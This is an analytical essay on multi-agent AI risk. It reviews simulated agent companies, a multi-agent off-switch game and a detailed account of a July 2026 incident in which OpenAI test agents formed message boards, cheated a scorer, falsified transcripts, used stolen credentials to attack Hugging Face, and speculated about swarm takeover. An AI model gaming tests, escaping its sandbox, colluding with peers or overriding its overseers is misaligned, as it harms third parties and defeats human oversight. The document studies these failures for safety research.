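OpenAI's models showed no general gap between companies and single agents. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as low for ethics as companies did. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their companies did worse at business.

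An agent can score high on ethics without concern for anyone. In the sepsis job, 45 of the 50 single Opus 4.5 agents wrote a simple prompt without examples, which tended to treat every patient. A program that treats every patient misses no cases, even if little thought went into it. Teams tried more methods, including some that treated patients selectively, and so found both the cheapest policies and the ones that missed the most cases.

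### An outage that disappeared from the records

Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, published in Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated company called Helios Field Services, where none of the agents has a reason as obvious as profit to behave badly. Five agents each have one job, running operations, finance, customer relations, engineering or compliance. An important customer, Clearwater Medical, has an outage, and a clock in the billing system tracks how long it lasts. If it goes beyond a set time, Helios owes the customer a credit and has to open a review.

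The cause involved a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent's note referred to "release timing" without naming that decision. The engineering agent worked from that note and left the decision out entirely. The operations agent read the engineering note and changed the repair job's status to "monitoring". By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause, and the clock had stopped although the outage had passed the limit.

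All five agents had received the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports and corrected nothing. Pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference. A single agent working through the same scenario with the same random seeds kept the records accurate.

Krishnan also lists the designs that did not work.

| Earlier design | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents had an obvious chance to lie about a cause | They stayed cautious |
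| Agents could downgrade the severity of an incident | The serious evidence was easy to see, and they kept the higher rating |
| Agents could manipulate a threshold through official controls | The right use of the controls was clear, and the clock stayed correct |
| Prompts told agents to read carefully and revise old explanations, or evidence appeared early | The test mostly measured whether agents followed instructions |
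| Every agent could read the same lasting memo | The agents behaved like a group editing one document |

If a scenario is revised until the agents fail, the result can't be used to estimate how often they would fail. Suppose each design had a 10% chance of producing a failure by luck. Six designs would produce at least one failure 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The search also biases the comparison with the single agent, because Krishnan looked for a scenario in which the team failed, not one in which the single agent did. Running both the team and the single agent again with new seeds would correct for this. Krishnan reports several scenarios that produced drift, but not how many runs each had or how often the records went wrong.

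The experiment is an existence proof, but its failed designs also suggest some easy precautions. Agents kept to the truth when they shared a memo, saw the evidence early or had instructions to revise old explanations. Helios had none of these protections, and many real companies that divide work between specialised agents might lack them too.

### Two agents that would each wait, and both act

A group can also resist correction when each of its members would accept it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this in a model where an agent doesn't know the value *u* of an action to the human in charge. The agent can act without asking, wait for the human to decide, or switch itself off. The human usually makes the better choice but sometimes errs, approving the action with probability

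e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent prefers to wait as long as μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). An uncertain agent therefore lets the human decide, and researchers call such an agent corrigible.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and the profit is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. The table lists agent 1's expected profit first, then agent 2's.

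| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

1. If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48).
2. If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 but could expect 0.41 by acting, so it acts.
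3. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too.
4. Agent 1 would expect −0.18 if it went back to waiting, so both keep acting.

Both agents override the manager, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited. Each acts first because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence agents, which each get a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. In either case, neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

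The advertising example depends on small margins and a manager who makes mistakes. If the manager always chose the more profitable option, waiting would never be worse than acting. Corrigibility also carries over to the group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues found failures with many other ways of combining the values, but they studied only two agents that choose at the same time and cannot talk, and they did not test language models.

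Although the margins are small, this result disproves the claim that well-behaved members guarantee a well-behaved group, because one counterexample is enough. It doesn't show how often real groups fail in this way. Anderson claims more broadly that many safety properties, including ease of monitoring, don't carry over from agents to groups.

### Which explanations need a group goal

The business language of the request alone cannot explain the consultancy gap, because single agents read the same request. That language may still affect companies more. When the researchers told Opus 4.1 agents to ignore ethics, single consultants refused more often, while companies wrote more profitable and less ethical plans. The researchers also built 90 random consultancies of 3 to 16 agents each. The share of agents told to ignore ethics clearly affected the scores, but the company's structure made little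 difference.

There is better evidence that narrow roles are a cause. In the consultancy, agents with broad responsibilities raised concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, mostly did not. Strange Loop Canon's *Homo Agenticus* calls agents "role-absorbed", meaning that they can do their own job well and ignore the institution around them. Agents can behave this way with only local goals.

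Information lost between roles explains how the cause of the outage disappeared, and this explanation assumes only that each agent worked from an incomplete summary. It doesn't explain why the agents changed nothing after the fifth round, when they all had the evidence. Krishnan suggests this happened because agents stick to their own earlier accounts and avoid work outside their job descriptions.

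Shen and colleagues suggest that agents in a team also take less responsibility, because each assumes that ethics is another agent's job. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent in Project Vend, was similarly lenient. If agents take less responsibility as a team grows, larger teams should behave worse. Ethics scores did fall with team size for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents scored about the same. The evidence for this explanation is therefore mixed, and reviewers may instead approve bad work out of deference.

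The treatment of objectors looks most like a group protecting its aim, but the agents' individual goals could also explain it. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them, and the proposal went ahead without the objectors. An agent that needs cost figures has its own reason to write to colleagues who supply them instead. The proposal could also survive objections by chance. If each of five agents independently refused half the time, all five would refuse only 3% of the time, and in every other case at least one agent would be left to continue the work. Copies of one model often refuse together, so the real effect is probably smaller. A better test would give the objector figures that the others need. If they still excluded it and their own work suffered, their individual goals would not be enough to explain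 the exclusion.

None of these mechanisms requires a group goal. The study by Shen and colleagues doesn't establish that a group may itself be an agent with worse aims than its members, although Anderson cites it in support of that idea. As in Pettit's court, a group can differ from its members simply because of how it combines their contributions. In the advertising example, the agents fail because each acts on its own beliefs, and a single agent in charge of both campaigns would have no rival to pre-empt.

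The consultancy plans support the explanation that agents carried out an assigned goal by unwelcome means. The news feed and Helios show miscoordination. At Helios, a misleading account also spread by contagion through the company's records.

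## The OpenAI incident of July 2026: how isolated agents became an organisation

Researchers designed the structure of the simulated consultancies and of Helios, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents built their own. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

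Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The accounts agree on the main events but are not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and drew on their findings for its own report.

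### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to reach the internet. It could install software from Artifactory, a package store that many sandboxes shared. Agents could see traces of one another's activity there, so they were never fully isolated. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do.

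The test's creators had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with more computation for reasoning were also more likely to join the board. The 1,200 agents on the board were therefore not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. Most were stuck, and many had a long time to look for another way to pass.

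About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Message boards since May

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI believes the habit came from training with an official collaboration tool, which had taught the model that working with other agents is useful. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

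OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that used Artifactory as an improvised board, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents took Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the board, and restarted its security tests the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not realise how significant the messages were.

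Erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned in training. Agents in the new tests were communicating again within a day, on two separate boards. The agent that started the larger board did not know about the first, which was already about five hours old. The July boards therefore look like fresh starts by agents with the same training rather than the old group resuming its work.

Later experiments suggest that such agents need little prompting to contact each other. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents began to coordinate after a single line in their configuration mentioned a shared board. Another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate, and they contacted other agents much more often. This is only rough evidence about the effects of training, because the added sentence did not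 change how the agents had been trained.

### A founder and its successor

The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. On 8 July it discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory whose names other agents could read. Seven hours later, at about 23:00 UTC, having concluded that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

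One of them soon suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task. The agents had a universal cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) shorter summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether a flag was right, so they could have submitted their flags and stopped. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. The group spent the following days trying to get past a check that did not exist, much as the AI Village's agents had spent four days looking for a mailing list.

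On the morning of 9 July, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the founder but could use far more computation before its run ended. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and current projects, along with the mistaken warning about the scorer. The founder kept working for some hours, but the new agent became the board's most important organiser.

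Nobody had appointed either agent. The successor got the role by offering more time and asking for the notes. The compiler team at Anthropic had also kept a project going after individual agents stopped, but a person had set up its shared files and told each new agent what to do.

### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack began as a side project. On 9 July the founder came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone on the board had access. The next morning another agent found login credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them. For the rest of that day some agents asked for access to datasets and tried to create accounts, while many others worked on different projects.

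Early on 11 July, the agent that had posted the credentials read data on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others then switched to the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, private data and source code. Wijk and colleagues report that participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board, though some may have taken part only briefly. Almost all the agents the researchers examined were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

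The successor sent some assignments but did not lead the attack. Two other agents, JAN183411 and LILY, became coordinators and divided the work into "lanes". JAN183411 had made the breakthrough that gave the group much deeper access that afternoon, and it gained authority because other agents needed that result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and stayed out.

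At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. The eleven agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline.

Activity then fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the agents that remained. The decline may mean that the attack depended on its coordinators, but it may also have happened because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, or because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. New organisers also appeared, including an agent called CDA23, which was coordinating others on 13 July when they returned to attacking Artifactory. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, by which time agents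 had broken into more of its own systems. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

### Names, messages and mailboxes

The board was only a list of folder names, so the agents had to invent a format. Nearly every message began with "zz", because the tool they used listed names in reverse alphabetical order and this put messages at the top. The founder's first message was:

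zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA

"HELP" gives the type of message, and the next two parts identify the program and its flaw. "NO_CONSUMER" means that nothing in the program used the output of the flawed code, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. Later messages usually also named a sender, a recipient and a place to reply.

Agents generally named themselves after their tasks. For example, 23619B, 23619E and 23619F seem to have been working on the same task. A name usually kept referring to the same agent, so other agents could ask for that agent again and remember what it had promised.

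The investigators received 1.2 million entries that began with "zz". Most were fragments of files, because one file could take up thousands of folder names. The investigators grouped the fragments and set aside entries they could not identify, which left about 75,000 messages and files for the week from 7 to 13 July.

| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 50% |
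| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Plans, claims, holds and other coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

So the agents used the board mostly to share information. But the figure for coordination is probably too low, because messages were sorted by how they began. One of the successor's assignments during the attack starts with the prefix for a reply, so it would count as information.

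Some conventions spread from agent to agent, and the records show how this happened with personal mailboxes. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder as its mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, 23619E apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list had become too long to read easily. It announced its mailbox and then tried to reply to 23619B by mailbox, but 23619B didn't have one. 23619B started using the system some hours later. About eight hours after 23619E's announcement, another agent looked at a mailbox, called this a "new convention" and made its own. By the end of 13 July, mailboxes had received about 19,500 entries.

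This is clearer evidence of contagion than most of the imitation in the AI Village, because an agent wrote down what it was copying. The first two mailboxes probably came from two agents that met the same problem, though they also looked like a spreading habit.

### Assignments and projects

The successor wrote that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to named agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 10% of all assignments on the board came from it while it was active. The share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These percentages are uncertain because they compare counts that used two different methods to identify assignments.

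Agents that accepted work from the successor often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that came from the successor, either directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Even so, the successor's decisions affected far more of the group than the agents it wrote to. It was never in sole charge, because most assignments came from elsewhere and agents could ignore assignments.

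Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents put most of their work into three large projects. One group tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier versions. Another tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to trick it. A third tried to change the records it thought the scorer would read. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contain entries that agents falsified as tests.

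The work on the scorer shows how different agents took over a project in turn. An agent called 49903 proposed an experiment to find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. Several agents tried it on 9 July, with limited success, and then interest faded. The successor read their reports, put two agents in charge and later added a third. It told them to recruit agents whose budgets were nearly used up, since the experiment could ruin a participant's own task. The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early on 11 July, one recruit got help from about a dozen others, and its experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

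Another project went badly despite having an owner and a plan. The agents' sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, and the agents tried to predict when this would happen. One agent predicted a wave of resets from very little evidence and told a team to get ready, but it was wrong. The successor then put a single agent in charge of predicting resets. That agent made no real progress, and two large waves around midnight on 10 July took the group by surprise. Another agent guessed when the next wave would come from the gap between those two, and persuaded others to hurry their experiments. The wave came much later than it had predicted.

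Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some experiments needed one agent to finish while others watched. But the group never found a general way past the imagined check during the week studied, and Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. In their experiments with teams, Kim and colleagues gave a single agent the same total budget for comparison, but nobody has done this for the incident.

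### Rules, duplicated work and conflict

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and stolen access, so one could easily ruin another's work. They developed a few rules to prevent this. A shared file or project could have an "owner". Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "GO" to let them proceed, and "VETO" to block a proposal.

Sometimes the rules worked well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B did not answer. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email,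 saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into.

At other times the rules had no practical effect. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its "HOLD". During the attack, an agent complained that a rival's programs were blocking a shared queue and that their operator had ignored requests to pause. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

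Authority was also easy to fake, since anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action the other had not wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Agents began signing messages only after the attack had peaked, so signatures cannot explain how hundreds of them had worked together on 11 July.

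OpenAI concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The swarm's rules resemble those of human software teams, and the models had probably seen many examples of such rules in their training data. OpenAI had also trained the internal model to delegate. So the agents had learned habits of organisation to draw on, but they chose when to use them and whom to follow. In Cursor's browser project, by contrast, engineers had decided both in advance.

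### How the investigators worked

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers and received the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so no person could have read them all. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents, did most of the analysis. The investigators checked selected passages by hand. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computation.

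The investigators' understanding changed as they got more transcripts. On their first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced messages about the attack, they found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could now identify which agent had written 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable for the main board. They are less informative about contacts elsewhere, though the investigators think these were a small part of the total.

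Accounts of how well the agents worked together are less certain. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, although they saw no sign of this.

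The order of events matters for deciding who influenced whom, but the transcripts did not include times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, though one estimate was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to trace how the attack grew over a day, but they may not show which of two agents had an idea first if only minutes separated them.

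The falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious, and they might have missed more skilful forgeries. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They were not asked to examine the message boards in training or anything after 13 July, so the account of both relies on OpenAI's own statements.

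The investigators could not test what would have happened without the successor, because they had no access to the internal model. OpenAI has since deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

The organisation served the goal the agents had been assigned, which was to pass the test, but they pursued it by unwelcome means. The group's conventions and some of its mistaken beliefs spread by contagion. The separate boards are evidence of correlated behaviour. The agents also overwrote and duplicated work, which is miscoordination.

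## The OpenAI incident of July 2026: did the group have a goal of its own?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm", took assignments from one another, and sometimes ruined their own chances in order to get information for the others. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two extreme readings. In one, the agents were an early machine civilisation, with institutions and a culture passed on to successors. In the other, OpenAI had an ordinary security failure, with a leaky sandbox, exposed credentials and an irresponsible test.

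*Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, by Newport, is sceptical and calls the explanation of the swarm "relatively mundane". It may well be, but a group could still have a goal that arose from a mundane mechanism. If this group had one, it may only have been the assigned goal of passing the test. It would be more surprising if strengthening the collective had become an end in itself, because nobody had asked for that.

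### Why the agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, on the morning of 11 July. It tagged every reason it found in an agent's written reasoning, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get the scorer's source code, or information about it or access to it | 97 |
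| Find a solution or other agents' transcripts in private data | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Help peers, strengthen the collective or return a favour | 21 |

About 60 agents were tagged as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail.

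Nearly all of these reasons serve the assigned goal. Information about the scorer would help the agent that found it and everyone else on the board, so the agents would behave the same way here whether they had private aims or a group aim. Only a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, which later coordinated much of the attack, hoped that old logs might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

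Some agents joined the attack because others already had. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like contagion, although the agent's other reason was that its task was impossible.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that people should pay attention when models call themselves a swarm, because a model's sense of its own identity matters. The agents' pronouns, at least, are poor evidence that the group had a goal of its own. One agent worried that ending its run early, though helpful to the team, would forfeit its own chance, which it called "our chance".

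### Experiments that could end a run

The best evidence for a group goal is that agents took risks that could gain them nothing. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that was "poisoned", meaning it had seen its flag by cheating. To get past this check, the group needed information that an agent could often obtain only by endangering its own run.

One method was a "trip-wire", a script that an agent left running when it submitted its answer. If the scorer then opened the flag file, the script sent a message to the board. The agent had shut down by then, so only other agents could use the result, and a faulty script could make the agent fail. In another experiment, an agent took down its own target program, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If that did not work, the agent could not recover the original. One organiser approved such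 a test on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

Some volunteers lost their runs. An agent called 53927 agreed to try something that might reset its container, promised to report back and never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes while agents were experimenting with falsified command output. In no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours did more than four stop, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiments caused the stops.

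Recruiters looked for agents with little computation left and sometimes pressured them. KAM1196A promised to sacrifice its run, apparently by submitting a deliberately wrong answer, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against it but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead. The flag that the agents had worked out by cheating would have passed, so KAM1196A may have unknowingly given up a success.

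Even an agent that cares only slightly about others could make such a choice. As an invented example, suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By running the experiment, it gives up 0.01 expected passes and adds 300 × 0.01 = 3 for the others. The sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values a peer's pass at least 1/300 as much as its own. If its chance of passing were 50%, it would have to value a peer's pass at least 1/6 as much as its own.

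Agents with good prospects are therefore more informative. The agent that invented the trip-wire, 49903, thought its flag was very likely correct. When its own turn came, it judged the experiment too risky and deleted its trip-wire minutes before submitting. An agent called EARLY is a better example of self-sacrifice, because it had a very large budget left. It hesitated, then agreed after others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". But EARLY was also poisoned and reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The investigators found this case late and could not determine how it ended.

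Self-interest still can't explain the trip-wires. It also fits poorly with the lack of free-riding: Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that pushed the shared work onto others while looking after their own tasks, though agents did prefer work that would also help themselves. But each agent may have been trying both to pass and to help its peers. Even without a group goal, this would lead to the same sacrifices whenever they set one agent back only a little and helped many others.

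Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the agents, partway through, that the scorer checked only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass and to help their peers would tell the others, submit their flags and leave. If strengthening the collective had become a goal in itself, many would stay and find new projects.

### Agents that already had the same aim

The first argument against a group goal concerns which agents joined. By OpenAI's figures, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones, and 7% were among the 700 solved ones. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47).

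Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. This may have made them more receptive to what they read on it, and may explain why none of them reported it. The agents who met there already had the same problem and the same inclination to cheat, so the group did not need to create a common aim.

The participation figures also call for caution, because they depend on which agents are counted. Almost all of a group of 533 agents joined the attack, but every agent in that group had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. About 58% of all the agents that used the board that week took part, although some of the rest had stopped running before the attack.

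A few agents showed restraint, but this was rare. One decided that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should avoid them. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but kept using stolen credentials. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no way to reach anyone. OpenAI's agents had no contact for help, unlike agents in the AI Village, whose prompts include a help address.

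The group's aim also stayed narrow. Agents falsified parts of their transcripts to fool the automatic scorer, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents were trying to evade people. A group that valued its own survival would have had good reason to hide from the people who could shut it down. But the investigation stopped at 13 July, so it did not examine why agents took control of some of OpenAI's own systems over the following week.

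### What training could explain

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers that drew them away from their goal. Much of its explanation is about what the models had learned earlier.

OpenAI found several cases in which training had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, copied the code and received a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a certain time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and also received a reward. Cheating and this kind of probing both became more common during training that contributed to the internal model.

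These agents had cheated when working alone, so each agent in July probably already had the tendency to cheat. The tendency also depends heavily on the situation. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure less than 1% as often with the prompt and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to test research models. If a model had a fixed aim of gaining control, it should be harder to restrain by changing its prompt and software.

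Agents may have obeyed one another because they were trained for teamwork, an explanation Anderson attributes to OpenAI. OpenAI trains its models to launch subagents, delegate work to them and exchange results. A subagent takes its task from another agent, so a model with this training may treat an assignment on a message board the same way. The transcripts offer some support for this. KAM1196A wrote, "We should obey collective," and a quarter of the 100 newcomers mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

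Deference doesn't explain why the organisers gave out assignments, but practice in the orchestrator's role might. The investigators did not examine the training. A good test would be to train two versions of a model, one with the subagent role and one without, and compare how readily they form such groups.

Anderson would be less worried if the model recruited other agents because of subagent training than if it had learned to do so as a general strategy for getting results. Developers can change one kind of training, but a strategy that helps with many tasks could return whenever they reward success.

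Another proposed explanation is that the agents cooperated because they were copies of one another. *Liquid intelligence* calls this explanation "empirically weak", because experiments suggest that models are no more willing to cooperate with copies of themselves than with other models. It reports replicating this result with GPT-5.6 Sol. But only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an internal model that outside researchers cannot test.

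If training taught the agents to help any peer that asked, then OpenAI would have unintentionally instilled the goal of helping the collective. That goal would not be emergent, even if it guided the whole group.

### Obstacles, new members and dead ends

Besides making sacrifices, a group with its own goal should find another way to reach it when something blocks the first, keep the goal as members change, and stop doing things that no longer help.

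The agents switched methods many times. Hugging Face rejected some connections from OpenAI's servers as bots, so agents went through a hacked computer elsewhere. When they could not get permission to read private datasets, they used stolen credentials and then a malicious dataset. After Hugging Face shut them out, they concentrated on Artifactory again and gained administrator access. But a single persistent agent would also do much of this, and OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent. The trip-wire project is better evidence that the group was steering, because its main organiser used reports from agents that had already finished to revive it, then had others recruit new volunteers.

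The work also continued as members changed. The founder handed its notes to a successor, and other organisers appeared after many agents stopped on 12 July. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.

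This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the newcomers were also taking OpenAI's tests and had been trained similarly. A stolen key is useful to any agent that needs access, whatever the agent that stole it was trying to do. Stronger evidence would be an agent with an unrelated assignment joining the group and adopting its aim, but neither report describes such a case.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agents dropped actions that proved useless. The main organiser had agents check whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the programs they were supposed to hack. They found no connection, and the organiser then seemed to drop the attack. This suggests that the attack was only a means of passing the test. However, the organiser's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of computation. Hundreds of other agents kept attacking although they had learned little about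 the scorer.

The agents also spent days on a check that did not exist. This is only weak evidence of an empty routine, because each agent shut down after submitting its flag and so could not tell the others whether it had passed.

### Would later groups be more ambitious?

Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three mechanisms for this and concedes that the July incident is mixed evidence for them. He writes that his core argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how agent swarms could indirectly lead to an AI takeover.

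He calls the first "formation." An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck and look for help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of agents have ambitious goals and 90% of those get stuck, compared with 5% of ordinary agents. Ambitious agents then make up about 15% of the stuck agents (0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95)).

OpenAI's agents sought help after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. If 22% of ordinary agents get stuck because their tasks are faulty, the share of agents with ambitious goals in the example falls to 4%. Anderson expects the mechanism to strengthen as models improve, because the agents that still get stuck will mostly be those with ambitious goals.

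The second mechanism, drift, is a change of goals within a swarm. An agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to win others over to it, so such goals may spread. Anderson concedes that this swarm kept to the unambitious goal of solving its tests. He adds that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than others for the same number of attempts. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to limit for now. In July, the group went from asking for ideas to controlling another company's servers, but the purpose stayed much the same.

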